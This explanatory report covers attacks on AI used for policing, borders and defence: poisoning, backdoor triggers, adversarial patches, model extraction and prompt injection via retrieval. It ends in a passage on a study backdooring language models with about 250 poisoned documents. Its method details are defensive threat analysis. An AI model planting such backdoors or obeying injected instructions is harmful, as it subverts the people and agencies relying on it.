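# Securing AI Used for Surveillance and National Security Against Data Poisoning, Backdoors, Evasion and Model Theft

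## What these systems are and how they can be attacked

Police forces, border agencies, armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence to sort through more pictures, network traffic and text than their staff could review. Most of this software uses machine learning, in which a training process extracts patterns from examples and the software applies them to new material, so a programmer does not have to write out the rules. This exposes it to attacks that older software did not face. An attacker may tamper with the training examples, the stored patterns or the material the system receives, and may sometimes infer from its answers which examples it learned from. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify these attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to give engineers and security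 staff a common language.

### Where they are in use

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras on busy streets to compare each passing face with a watch list, a file of people the force wants to find. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, more than three million faces passed the cameras in one year and set off 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists the figures for each deployment. On 29 December 2025, the cameras scanned 34,400 faces in the city centre in a little over four hours, compared them with a list of 8,684 people and produced 11 alerts, none of which the force recorded as false.

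These are the forces' own figures, and outsiders cannot always check them. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the Met has not released the full evaluation behind a similar claim for its Croydon pilot. A larger gap for security is that the Manchester register counts true and false alerts but not misses, because nobody knows when a wanted person has walked past undetected. The register would therefore look the same whether a wanted person had deceived the system or none had passed the cameras.

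Number-plate readers find the plate in a picture, convert it to text and look it up in a list. British police run a national network of these readers. Video analysis searches footage for a kind of object or movement. An early military example is Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to pick out objects on the ground in drone video, described in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019).

The name survives in Maven Smart System, which *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) classes as a decision support system, software that gathers and analyses data and recommends actions to a human decision-maker. Such systems take in imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units and social media feeds, and can draft the orders that follow a decision. In 2022, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in Iraq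 in 2003. Other things also changed over those 19 years, so the ratio is a poor measure of what AI alone contributed. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, according to the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

Analysts and commanders also use language models, programs that generate text, to summarise and draft documents. The clearest example is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models.

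Computer networks have used machine-learning defences for longer. Spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors all classify traffic as harmless or harmful. Vassilev and colleagues list two commercial products, Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter, among the systems that researchers have got past.

### Training data, models, weights and queries

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples, called the training data. For face matching, the examples are photographs, each with a label identifying the person. In symbols, the goal is to find the weights *w* that minimize the sum of *L*(*f*(*x*; *w*), *y*) over all the examples, where *x* is a photograph, *y* is its label, *f*(*x*; *w*) is the model's output and *L* measures how wrong that output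 is. A query is a single input that someone sends to the finished model to get an answer.

A face-matching model turns each picture into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Training pushes templates of the same person close together and those of different people apart. To compare two pictures, the software computes a score for how close their templates are and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. The Metropolitan Police never sets the threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64. The score measures only closeness, so 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person. With a higher threshold, police stop fewer innocent people but miss more wanted people.

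### A border agency and its cameras

A border agency might install cameras over the arrivals hall of a ferry port and use a face recognition model built by a supplier. The software checks travellers' faces against the agency's watch list of several thousand people. When it finds a match, an officer on the floor gets an alert on a handset, compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the traveller.

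A very similar system has been tried at Holyhead, the Welsh port for ferries from Dublin. The Home Office's *IE LFR Legal Mandate 2.0* describes comparing disembarking passengers with a list of people who are under deportation orders or wanted on warrant for immigration-related offences. The department says it uses faces because these people may change their names or carry false documents. Biometric Update's *UK live facial recognition trial on again at Holyhead for immigration enforcement* relays the Home Office's account that trials in November 2025 scanned 7,500 faces and led to one arrest, with no incorrect alerts. The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches* reports that three more days of scanning in February 2026, against a list of 6,535, produced no matches. The published numbers are too limited to establish whether the system missed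 someone on the list or nobody on it was travelling.

### One face, from collection to alert

In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds training data so that the model trained on it behaves as they want. In the imagined port, the opportunity arises years earlier, when a man uploads a portrait to a public website and the supplier copies it, along with many others, into a training set. Crude poisoning makes the model less accurate for everyone, which routine accuracy tests will usually reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the results only for a few chosen people, so the model may well pass the same tests.

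Next, a worker gives the portrait an identity number, which marks it for training as a picture of the same man as others with that number. Developers may contract this work out, as Comiter found early military projects doing. A dishonest labeller can file one person's face under another person's number. Data with correct labels can still be poisoned, because in clean-label poisoning the attacker changes only the images.

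Training then turns the collection into weights. If an attacker has planted pictures that share some feature, such as a certain pair of sunglasses, under one identity, the model may learn to treat the sunglasses as that identity. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. The model performs normally on faces without the sunglasses. Vassilev and colleagues cite face recognition experiments that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Someone inside the supplier could instead alter the weights directly, an attack called model poisoning in NIST's taxonomy.

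The finished model does not include the man's portrait itself, but it may retain traces of it, since neural networks memorise some of their training data. Membership inference works out whether a particular record, such as the portrait, was in that data. Model inversion uses the model or its outputs to reconstruct features of the training data, such as a face. The reconstructions resemble the training images but do not recover the originals.

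The supplier sends the agency a file of model weights. Unless the file comes with provenance, a verifiable record of where the data and the model came from and who changed them, the agency has little to rely on except the supplier's word.

After a court orders the man's deportation, the agency photographs him in custody, runs the picture through the model and stores the template on its watch list. This step doesn't retrain the model. Deleting his entry would be ordinary database tampering, which NIST leaves to conventional security guides, but it would keep the cameras from flagging him as effectively as a more sophisticated attack would.

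A man who was once photographed in custody returns by ferry with another name in his passport. A camera captures his face, and a face recognition system compares it with the custody photograph. The similarity score is, say, 0.71, which is above the threshold of 0.64, so the system sends an alert to an officer's handset.

Evasion targets this last stage, changing the input to a trained model so that it errs, without altering its training. The man wants his score below 0.64, while someone else might want a high score against another person's entry. An attacker can use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make an image model miss or misread whatever carries it. In an early experiment, researchers printed spectacle frames that could make face recognition miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Evasion doesn't always require computing. Vassilev and colleagues include among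 their real cases a man who, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driving licences past an online identity check.

Someone who can submit many pictures for comparison and read the scores may attempt model extraction, which means rebuilding the model, or a close copy, from its answers. A stolen camera unit that runs the model on board could also give an attacker access to it. A traveller in the hall would struggle to extract the model because he never sees a score, only whether an officer stops him. A dishonest employee has far better access, as does anyone who can buy the same product.

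An analyst may ask a language model what an agency's files contain about a man seen on camera. In a step called retrieval, the software fetches documents from a collection and gives them to the model along with the question. An attacker can exploit this step through prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them. The attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

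### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks partly by what they break. An attack on integrity makes the system give the answers the attacker wants. An attack on availability keeps the system from doing its work, either by ruining its accuracy or by feeding it inputs that take far more computation than usual. An attack on confidentiality, which NIST calls a "privacy" attack, extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's limits on the output.

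| Attack | Point on the path | What it breaks | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Collection and labelling | Integrity or availability | Control of some training data |
| Backdoor | Collection to delivery, then again at the camera | Integrity | Control of training data, weights or training code, plus a chance to present the trigger |
| Evasion, including adversarial patches | Camera | Integrity | Control of the input |
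| Model extraction | Answers, or a captured device | Confidentiality | Queries, or the device itself |
| Model inversion | Answers or weights | Confidentiality | Queries or the weights |
| Membership inference | Answers or weights | Confidentiality | Queries or the weights, and the record in question |
| Prompt injection | Text that reaches a language model | Any of the three, or misuse limits | Control of a document the model will read, or of the prompt |

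In the training formula, poisoning changes *x* and *y* before training, which changes *w*. Evasion changes an *x* that the model receives after training and does not affect *w*. Extraction tries to recover *w*, or at least a function that behaves like *f*. The likelihood of each attack depends on the agency's enemies and suppliers, and the table does not rank the attacks by likelihood.

What an attacker knows about the model matters as much as what they control. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Many attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the network's design but not its weights. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute, design an attack against it and then use that attack on the real target. Testers have reason to assume white-box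 access even where no real attacker has it, because it gives them the worst case. That case includes an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended error, therefore means very little unless one knows what access the attacker had and which defences were running.

### Why there may be no line of code to fix

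A security hole in an ordinary program usually comes from a mistake that someone can find in the code and correct. Comiter's central point is that a learned system can fail without any such mistake. Even when the data is clean, the code is correct and the accuracy is excellent, a printed pattern can still fool the model. The fault lies in behaviour that emerged from training, spread over weights that no engineer wrote and that nobody can simply read. It can even be hard to tell an attack from a model that is just performing badly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such flaws often cannot be patched the way software can, and expects robustness to come mostly from the system around the model, through redundant components and people who can step in.

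Comiter was writing in 2019, and some of that pessimism is now out of date. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that have held up to a degree. One is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Others give mathematical guarantees within narrow limits. But adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and the widely used algorithms lack security proofs like those of modern cryptography. Most defences are used because they seem to work, which is weaker evidence than it sounds because researchers have broken so many of them.

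AI systems differ from ordinary software but share some of its weaknesses. A saboteur who plants a backdoor through the training code leaves a faulty line of code behind. Patching a server will not fix a model's blind spots, but an attacker who stole the model's weights may well have got in through an unpatched server.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Calling this field dual-use sometimes means that one technique serves both attacker and defender. In adversarial training, for example, the defender has to generate the attacks first. Engineers also run membership inference against their own models to measure how much information the models leak. Comiter extends the idea to moral questions with the example of glasses that defeat face recognition. Whether the wearer counts as an attacker depends largely on who operates the cameras, since the glasses help a kidnapper hide from the police and would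 also help a Uyghur in Xinjiang hide from the Chinese state.

An intruder may also turn a surveillance system against its owner. A border agency's cameras, for example, film its own officers on every shift, so someone with access to the video could learn when the hall is thinly staffed. Someone able to edit the watch list could add an undercover officer's face and use the agency's alerts to track her. A smuggler who can read the list would know which couriers not to send. Armies face a harder version of the problem because they lose equipment. An enemy who captures a drone with the model on board can study it at leisure and work out which patterns will fool other drones that carry the same model.

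## Mapping a system and ranking its threats

No agency has the staff to guard equally against everything in NIST's taxonomy, so security teams usually use threat modelling to decide what to deal with first. According to a chapter on AI security from No Starch Press, a team draws a boundary around the system, lists what needs protecting, traces how data moves between the parts and only then lists the threats. A team that begins with famous attacks can easily miss an ordinary weakness, such as a maintenance password that the supplier never changed.

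### Listing the parts and who can reach them

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, sort the parts of an AI system into learned models, data, software libraries, the run-time environment and hardware. Their examples show why the inventory should include the less obvious parts. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to Python's public software index with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Some computers installed the fake, which collected usernames and files and sent them out. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a public repository, with code that could run on the computer of anyone who opened them. Shrinking a model to fit a small device can also create a vulnerability, because researchers have built backdoors that appear only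 after the conversion.

For each part, the team asks who can alter it and who can read it. The answers for the imagined ferry port might look like this:

| Part | Who can alter it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | Anyone whose pictures the supplier copies; contract labellers | The supplier; in part, the public |
| Training code and weights | The supplier's engineers; authors of the libraries they use | The supplier |
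| Model file at the agency | Administrators; the supplier, through updates | Administrators; anyone who steals a camera that runs the model |
| Watch list and match threshold | Staff who manage entries; administrators | The same staff; perhaps partner agencies |
| Cameras and their network | Installers and maintenance contractors | The same contractors; control-room staff |
| The face in front of the camera | The traveller | Anyone in the hall |
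| Documents the language model searches | Anyone who can get a document into the files | Analysts |

Each attack needs a particular combination of these permissions. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) lists the combination for each attack. The team can set aside an attack if no plausible enemy has the permissions it needs, although a bribe or a stolen password may give an enemy permissions it lacked.

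The team can then check for gaps by going through MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers and researchers have used against AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains it. The catalogue doesn't rank the techniques by how much they matter to a particular owner. To rank them, the team has to compare the access each attack needs, its cost to the attacker, its chance of success and the harm it would do.

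### The case for treating AI attacks as a new problem

Researchers disagree about how high to rank attacks on the model itself. Comiter argues that they form a new class, because code reviews, staff training and bug bounties are all aimed at human mistakes. He also argues that the difficult mathematics won't keep attackers away. Deepfakes rest on equally difficult research, yet amateurs made them in large numbers once somebody had packaged the method in an app. Tools for attacking models already existed in 2019, and he thought turning them into one-click software would take a weekend.

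The comparison is weaker for a border camera, because someone making a deepfake can see the result and try again in private, while a traveller gets one attempt and never sees his score. Comiter gives a better example, a military system that recognises enemy aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if the owner guarded its data perfectly, the system could still be vulnerable, because the enemy has the same aircraft and can collect its own signatures. Comiter therefore wants the owner to ask, before building anything, what the AI adds, how easily someone could attack it, what damage would follow, what would be lost without it and whether an alternative exists.

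*Hacking AI*, a CSET primer (Lohn, 2020), shows how little effort the computing part of an attack can take. Lohn altered a photograph of a Georgetown University building so slightly that people would struggle to see the difference. An image classifier that had been 85.8 per cent confident the photograph showed a castle became 99.9 per cent confident it showed a triceratops. No version of the attack needed more than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second.

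But Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier and fed the picture directly into it. He acknowledges that getting an attack to its target is harder in some cases than in others, and that forcing one specific error usually takes more knowledge than causing any error at all. Comiter also concedes that attackers often need stolen data or model details, and that ordinary security therefore makes some AI attacks harder.

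### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

Lohn also co-wrote the study that most directly challenges the high ranking. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examines how well such attacks would work in a military operation. RAND, a US research organisation, published it for the Pentagon in 2022. In its scenario, US forces use cameras, imaging radar and intercepted speech to search for a valuable enemy asset. People can review only a little of this material, so software sorts it first and they check whatever it flags.

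The study covers a narrow scenario in which the enemy only tries to hide and can change only physical things, such as paint, stickers or its own transmissions. It therefore leaves out decoys, which could swamp analysts with false alarms. It also does not test poisoned training data. RAND excluded tampering inside US networks partly because an intruder who got that far could launch more destructive attacks. Such an intruder might still prefer quiet tampering, since destruction would reveal the break-in.

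The team first measured how much secrecy protects a model, using a small image classifier with 73 per cent accuracy. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data, and had to build a substitute model, still cut it to 18 per cent. The researchers also tried keeping spare models in case an attacker stole the one in use. They had to split the training data three ways, which produced weaker models. The attack that had cut the single model's accuracy to 18 per cent cut theirs to 10–12 per cent.

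Next, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the three detection models. Patches added digitally to test images reduced detection almost to zero. Printed patches on the Jeep confused the models at lower altitudes, but above roughly 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. They estimate that, at realistic surveillance distances, a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is useless for a moving vehicle.

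They also calculate that at 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would still let the software find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But consecutive frames show the same patch from nearly the same angle, so the errors probably cluster, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

For radar, the researchers simulated placing foot-wide metal reflectors on vehicles. The model's score for finding and naming objects correctly fell from 57 to 32 on a scale of 0 to 100, then returned to 56 after they retrained it on examples with reflectors. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which can prompt a closer look. More sophisticated transmitters might hide a vehicle from radar, but they would fool human analysts too, so RAND does not count them as a weakness of AI.

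Crude methods beat computed attacks most clearly in the speech test. Software identified the right speaker in 82 per cent of Mandarin recordings. Computed noise lowered that to 70 per cent, ordinary static to 56 and a reduced sampling rate to 32. However, the comparison favours the crude methods, because Zhang and colleagues took their computed attack from research on transcription software, where it can succeed every time, and used it against speaker identification. They mention FAKEBOB, an attack designed for speaker recognition, which had succeeded in 70–100 per cent of tests played through the air. Such tests usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone, but the team thought this kind of attack might be approaching practical use.

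RAND expects combining sensors to make hiding even harder, since a printed patch does not affect radar. Letting the sensors vote may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues point to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time. They recommend tracking an object across sensors and over time, even when its label changes. Lohn's primer had already described a similar remedy, in which self-driving cars use several independent cues before crossing a junction.

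The study makes a strong case that computed patterns are a poor way to hide a vehicle from a distant aircraft. This finding applies less well to a port camera, which sees a face from a few metres away, because much of the protection against such patterns comes from distance. RAND's economic argument transfers better, because an enemy has little reason to compute a pattern if something cheaper works. RAND therefore begins its threat assessment by asking whether anyone wants to interfere with the system, then what they could plausibly do, what it would cost them and what countermeasures would cost the defender.

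### Break-ins, surveys and the price of robustness

Smith and Ingram, both at Sandia National Laboratories, say that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, "assuming cyber access", but gaining that access may be the hardest part. They base the comparison on earlier research and do not measure it themselves.

More usefully, they point out that intruders may slow the system down, flood it with false alarms or make it less accurate instead of stealing data. At the port, someone with an administrator's password could raise the match threshold from 0.64 and make the cameras miss more wanted people. No data would leave the network, so monitoring designed to catch theft might not detect the change.

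Practitioners also tend to worry more about ordinary security than about attacks on machine learning. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Evasion and poisoning had occurred in practice, but problems such as poor access control and stolen computing resources seemed to cause more concern. Low concern may partly reflect unfamiliarity, because only 28.7 per cent claimed knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and those who did rated individual attacks as more worrying. The results are weak evidence about intelligence agencies, since healthcare and IT security were the largest sectors in the sample.

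In their 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that all six of the most-studied attacks could apply to systems in industry. They also found that researchers often assume the attacker has more queries or more of the training data than is realistic. If an outsider can reach only 1 per cent of a company's data, most published poisoning attacks won't work as described. But Alina Oprea, a co-author of the NIST taxonomy, said in a NIST announcement that most of the attacks in the taxonomy are fairly easy to mount and that a few dozen samples can be enough for poisoning. These views may differ partly because attackers have different goals, since ruining a model's overall accuracy should take more bad data than changing its answer for one face.

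A realistic attack doesn't always justify using a model built to resist it. Such robust models are less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) defines risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. It assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds. Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust and *p* the share of inputs that come from attackers. If all errors cost the same and training costs are ignored, the two models have the same expected cost when *z* = *Ap*. With 95 per cent accuracy and attacks in 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using.

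Some errors at a border do more harm than others. If a successful attack does harm *cₐ* and an ordinary error does harm *cₙ*, then by the same reasoning the robust model is the better choice when *p cₐ*(*A* − *z*) is greater than (1 − *p*) *cₙ z*. Almost no ferry passengers are trying to fool the camera, so *p* is tiny, but *cₐ* could be enormous if the person who gets through is dangerous. Nobody has good figures for either. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models and recommend cheaper protections, such as cryptographic signatures that reveal tampering with data. Their advice is for the average organisation, which has fewer determined enemies than a border agency.

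### Starting from weaknesses in generative AI

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a RAND framework published in July, examines each part of a generative AI system for weaknesses, rather than starting from a catalogue of attacks. It covers the system from the training data, through the step that splits text into units and the layers of the network, to the interfaces where people enter questions. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability.

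An inventory should list weaknesses rather than attacks. A team can go through its components, record each weakness and make someone responsible for it, even if no one has published an attack that exploits it. One weakness may also expose the system to several attacks. For example, a language model that can't reliably separate instructions from data could leak a file or write a false summary, depending on the instructions an attacker plants.

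Alhajjar and colleagues consider training data the greatest overall risk, since a flaw introduced there can spread to every deployment and persist. They also see major exposure wherever outside text enters the system, including through retrieval. Many of these weaknesses can be only partly patched, so owners have to rely on limits on what the system may do, provenance checks and monitoring. Generative models can also respond differently to the same input, so Alhajjar and colleagues want large numbers of trials instead of a single pass-or-fail test. These points apply to the port analysts' language model, but the face matcher isn't generative and needs its own assessment.

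### Reading an empty incident record

Past incidents would be the natural basis for ranking threats, but few are on record. *Position* (2024), a proposal for reporting AI security incidents, lists cases such as malicious software packages and malware that got past detectors, but finds no sign that such incidents are widespread. The public record is bound to include even fewer incidents involving secret systems, because agencies classify their failures and a successful evasion produces no alert to investigate. Staff may also not recognise an attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews in which practitioners knew little about these threats because functionality took priority.

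A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence of safety when an attack would probably have been noticed and made public. If the chance of that is *d*, and we ignore false reports, the lack of reports multiplies the odds that an attack has happened by 1 − *d*. For a popular public chatbot, *d* may be quite high, so the lack of reports is somewhat reassuring. For a classified targeting system, *d* is probably close to zero, so the odds barely change. Officials would be wrong to treat the lack of reports as proof of safety or as a sign of hidden attacks. They still have to judge the risk from who has access, who has a motive and what their own tests find.

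### Ranking the threats to the border cameras

The ranking below assumes that the port's likely enemies are people on the watch list and smuggling networks with enough money to bribe someone. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, and an agency should replace them with test results where it can.

| Rank | Attack | Access needed | Cost to attacker | Chance of success | Consequence |
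|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing or copying the watch list, or raising the threshold | A staff or contractor account | A bribe or stolen password | High once inside | Cameras miss people until someone checks the records; smugglers learn whom to send |
| 2 | Covering the face or taking another route | None | Almost nothing | Fair, though officers may notice a covered face | One missed person at a time, with no trace |
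| 3 | Malicious code in a model file, update or library | A place in the supply chain | Moderate | Good if the agency opens files unchecked | The intruder may gain the access needed for rank 1 |
| 4 | Prompt injection against the analysts' language model | A document in the searchable files | Low | Unknown without testing | False or missing information about a traveller |
| 5 | A computed pattern on glasses or clothing | The traveller's own appearance, and preferably a similar model | Moderate, with some skill | Uncertain; he gets one try and sees no score | A missed person, or a match to someone else |
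| 6 | A backdoor planted at the supplier | Training data, code or weights, then the camera | High, with a long wait | Uncertain, but ordinary accuracy tests may miss it | Anyone with the trigger could pass wherever the model is in use |
| 7 | Poisoned photographs on public websites | The ability to upload pictures | Low | Poor; the supplier may never copy them | Errors for every customer of the supplier |
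| 8 | Model extraction, model inversion or membership inference | Scores, weights or a captured camera | Moderate | Poor for a traveller, better for an insider | Easier evasion later, or exposure of people in the training data |

Watch-list tampering ranks above a covered face because one change can defeat every camera and last for months. The two are close, and an agency that checks its list against court records every day could reasonably reverse their order. Computed patterns rank below ordinary concealment because they cost more and achieve much the same result. They would rank higher if a smuggling network designed one pair of glasses that worked for many customers without attracting an officer's attention.

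Malicious code ranks above a backdoor mainly because attackers have already distributed such code through public repositories. Poisoned photographs rank low because a smuggler at one port has little control over what a face-matching supplier collects. Alhajjar and colleagues put training data first, but they are assessing weaknesses across generative AI rather than threats to a single system.

Backdoors would rank near the top if the attacker were a hostile intelligence service. It could place an employee at the supplier and wait years, and if several countries bought the same model, one backdoor would work at all their borders. The ranking would also change if the agency used the model for passport gates, where a match lets the traveller in. An attacker could then cross the border by being mistaken for someone else, so computed patterns would deserve much more of the testing budget.

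## Checking training data for poisoning

An agency that buys a face recognition model may never see the photographs used to train it, and one that trains its own may have millions, too many for staff to inspect. Which checks are worth doing depends on what a poisoned example does during training, how many an attacker needs and how the attacker gets them into the training data.

### How bad examples move the weights

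Each step of training takes one example (in practice a batch of them) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's error on it:

*w* ← *w* − *η* ∇*L*(*f*(*x*; *w*), *y*)

The gradient, ∇*L*, gives the rate at which the error would change as each weight increased, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a labeller files one traveller's photograph under another traveller's number, the step moves the weights towards confusing the two. Correctly labelled photographs of the same people move the weights back, so a few wrong labels usually do little damage.

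An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to outweigh the clean examples in its training data. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this an untargeted attack. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) credits Biggio and colleagues with one of the earliest formal accounts, published in 2012 for an older type of classifier. Mei and Zhu later wrote the attacker's task as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train the model on the clean data plus a set of poisoned examples *P*, which produces weights *ŵ*(*P*). The outer problem is to find the *P* that maximizes *V*(*ŵ*(*P*)), the model's error on separate test examples. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate *P*, so attackers approximate the solution.

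Targeted attacks and backdoors leave general performance unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a very simple backdoor. The experimenters pick 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images at random from the non-target classes, put a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each and relabel them all as class 0. After training, they test the model on clean images and then on images from the non-target classes with the square added. An ordinary acceptance test covers only clean images, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger cannot run the second test.

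Backdoors can be cheap because honest data almost never contains the trigger. Nothing in it pushes the weights back.

### False labels and altered images

How an attacker can poison training data depends on whether he controls the labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) distinguishes attackers who assign labels themselves from those who supply images for the trainer to label. An attacker who assigns the labels can add the trigger to images from any class and label them as the class he wants. If the trainer assigns them, the attacker has to add the trigger to images that already belong to that class.

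Correct labels make the attack harder to spot but also weaker, as *NT-ML* (2025) found for images, probably because the model can already recognise these pictures from their ordinary features without learning the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), attacks with correct labels needed two to three times the poisoning rate to work as well as those with false labels. Some attackers overcome this weakness by altering the image so that a person still sees what the label describes, but the model's internal representation of it is close to that of the attacker's target. A reviewer who checks every label against its picture would catch the false labels but approve all the correctly labelled poisoned images.

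False labels can also poison a model without a trigger. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack that adds examples of something the model has no category for and labels them all as one known class. Suppose a military classifier had no category for a new missile launcher. An attacker could label pictures of the launcher as "lorry", and the model would learn to classify it as one. Tests on the existing categories would miss the problem because they would contain no launchers.

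### Experiments on faces, satellite images and radar

Face anti-spoofing software checks that a camera is looking at a live person rather than a photograph or a screen. It matters most at unattended passport gates. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) took the features of one fake, a face shown on a screen, and embedded them in photographs of live people. The altered photographs looked almost unchanged and were still correctly labelled "live". The researchers replaced some of the live photographs in two public collections, SiW (165 people) and OULU-NPU (55 people), with the altered ones, and trained two existing detectors on the modified collections.

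| Detector and test | Injection rate | Average error before | Average error after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN on SiW, trained on printed fakes and tested on screens | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| PatchNet on SiW, varied poses and expressions | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| PatchNet on OULU-NPU, different cameras | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

The error is the average of the rate at which the detector accepts fakes and the rate at which it rejects live people. Iwamatsu and colleagues describe the error in the first case as almost unchanged, but it rose by half, which anyone with a clean model for comparison should notice. The second case is more worrying because the detector always accepted the chosen fake and otherwise did slightly better than before. STDN resisted the attack on that test.

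These injection rates are very high. A stranger uploading portraits could not replace half of a training set, although a company that sells the whole set could. The success rate applies only to the attacker's chosen fake, so the experiment doesn't show that the gate would open for an arbitrary photograph.

Research on overhead images began with visible triggers and false labels. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes an early attack on a land-use classifier and a later one that hid the trigger more carefully using wavelets, which split a picture into coarse and fine detail. Research then extended to radar images. In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for triggers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates. They looked for triggers that succeeded often and changed the image as little as possible, while keeping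 the model's ordinary error close to that of a clean model. They tested the attack on six types of model using two datasets: MSTAR, a US Air Force collection of ground targets, and FUSAR-Ship, a collection of ships seen by China's Gaofen-3 satellite. The attack succeeded more often and was less visible than five earlier backdoor attacks.

But the trigger is a pattern of pixels, and a tank crew cannot add pixels to an enemy's radar image. They would need an object that produces the pattern when the radar scans it, or an accomplice who could alter the image before it reaches the classifier. Metal reflectors like those RAND simulated might work as a physical trigger, but that would need testing.

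Allies who won't share raw radar images may train a model jointly, with each partner sending changes to the weights instead of data. One dishonest partner can then poison the shared model without anyone else seeing its images. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) describes a defence that tracks each partner's updates over many rounds and gives suspicious ones less influence. On MSTAR and a set of ship images, it reduced the success of backdoor attacks more than existing defences for joint training did. Video is also vulnerable, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) includes attacks that make an object disappear from a detector's output.

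### The 250-document study and its limits

Because language models learn from so much text, researchers used to express the amount an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, typically 0.1 per cent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

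The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

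One hundred poisoned documents were not enough at any model size. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of all four sizes by the end of training, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

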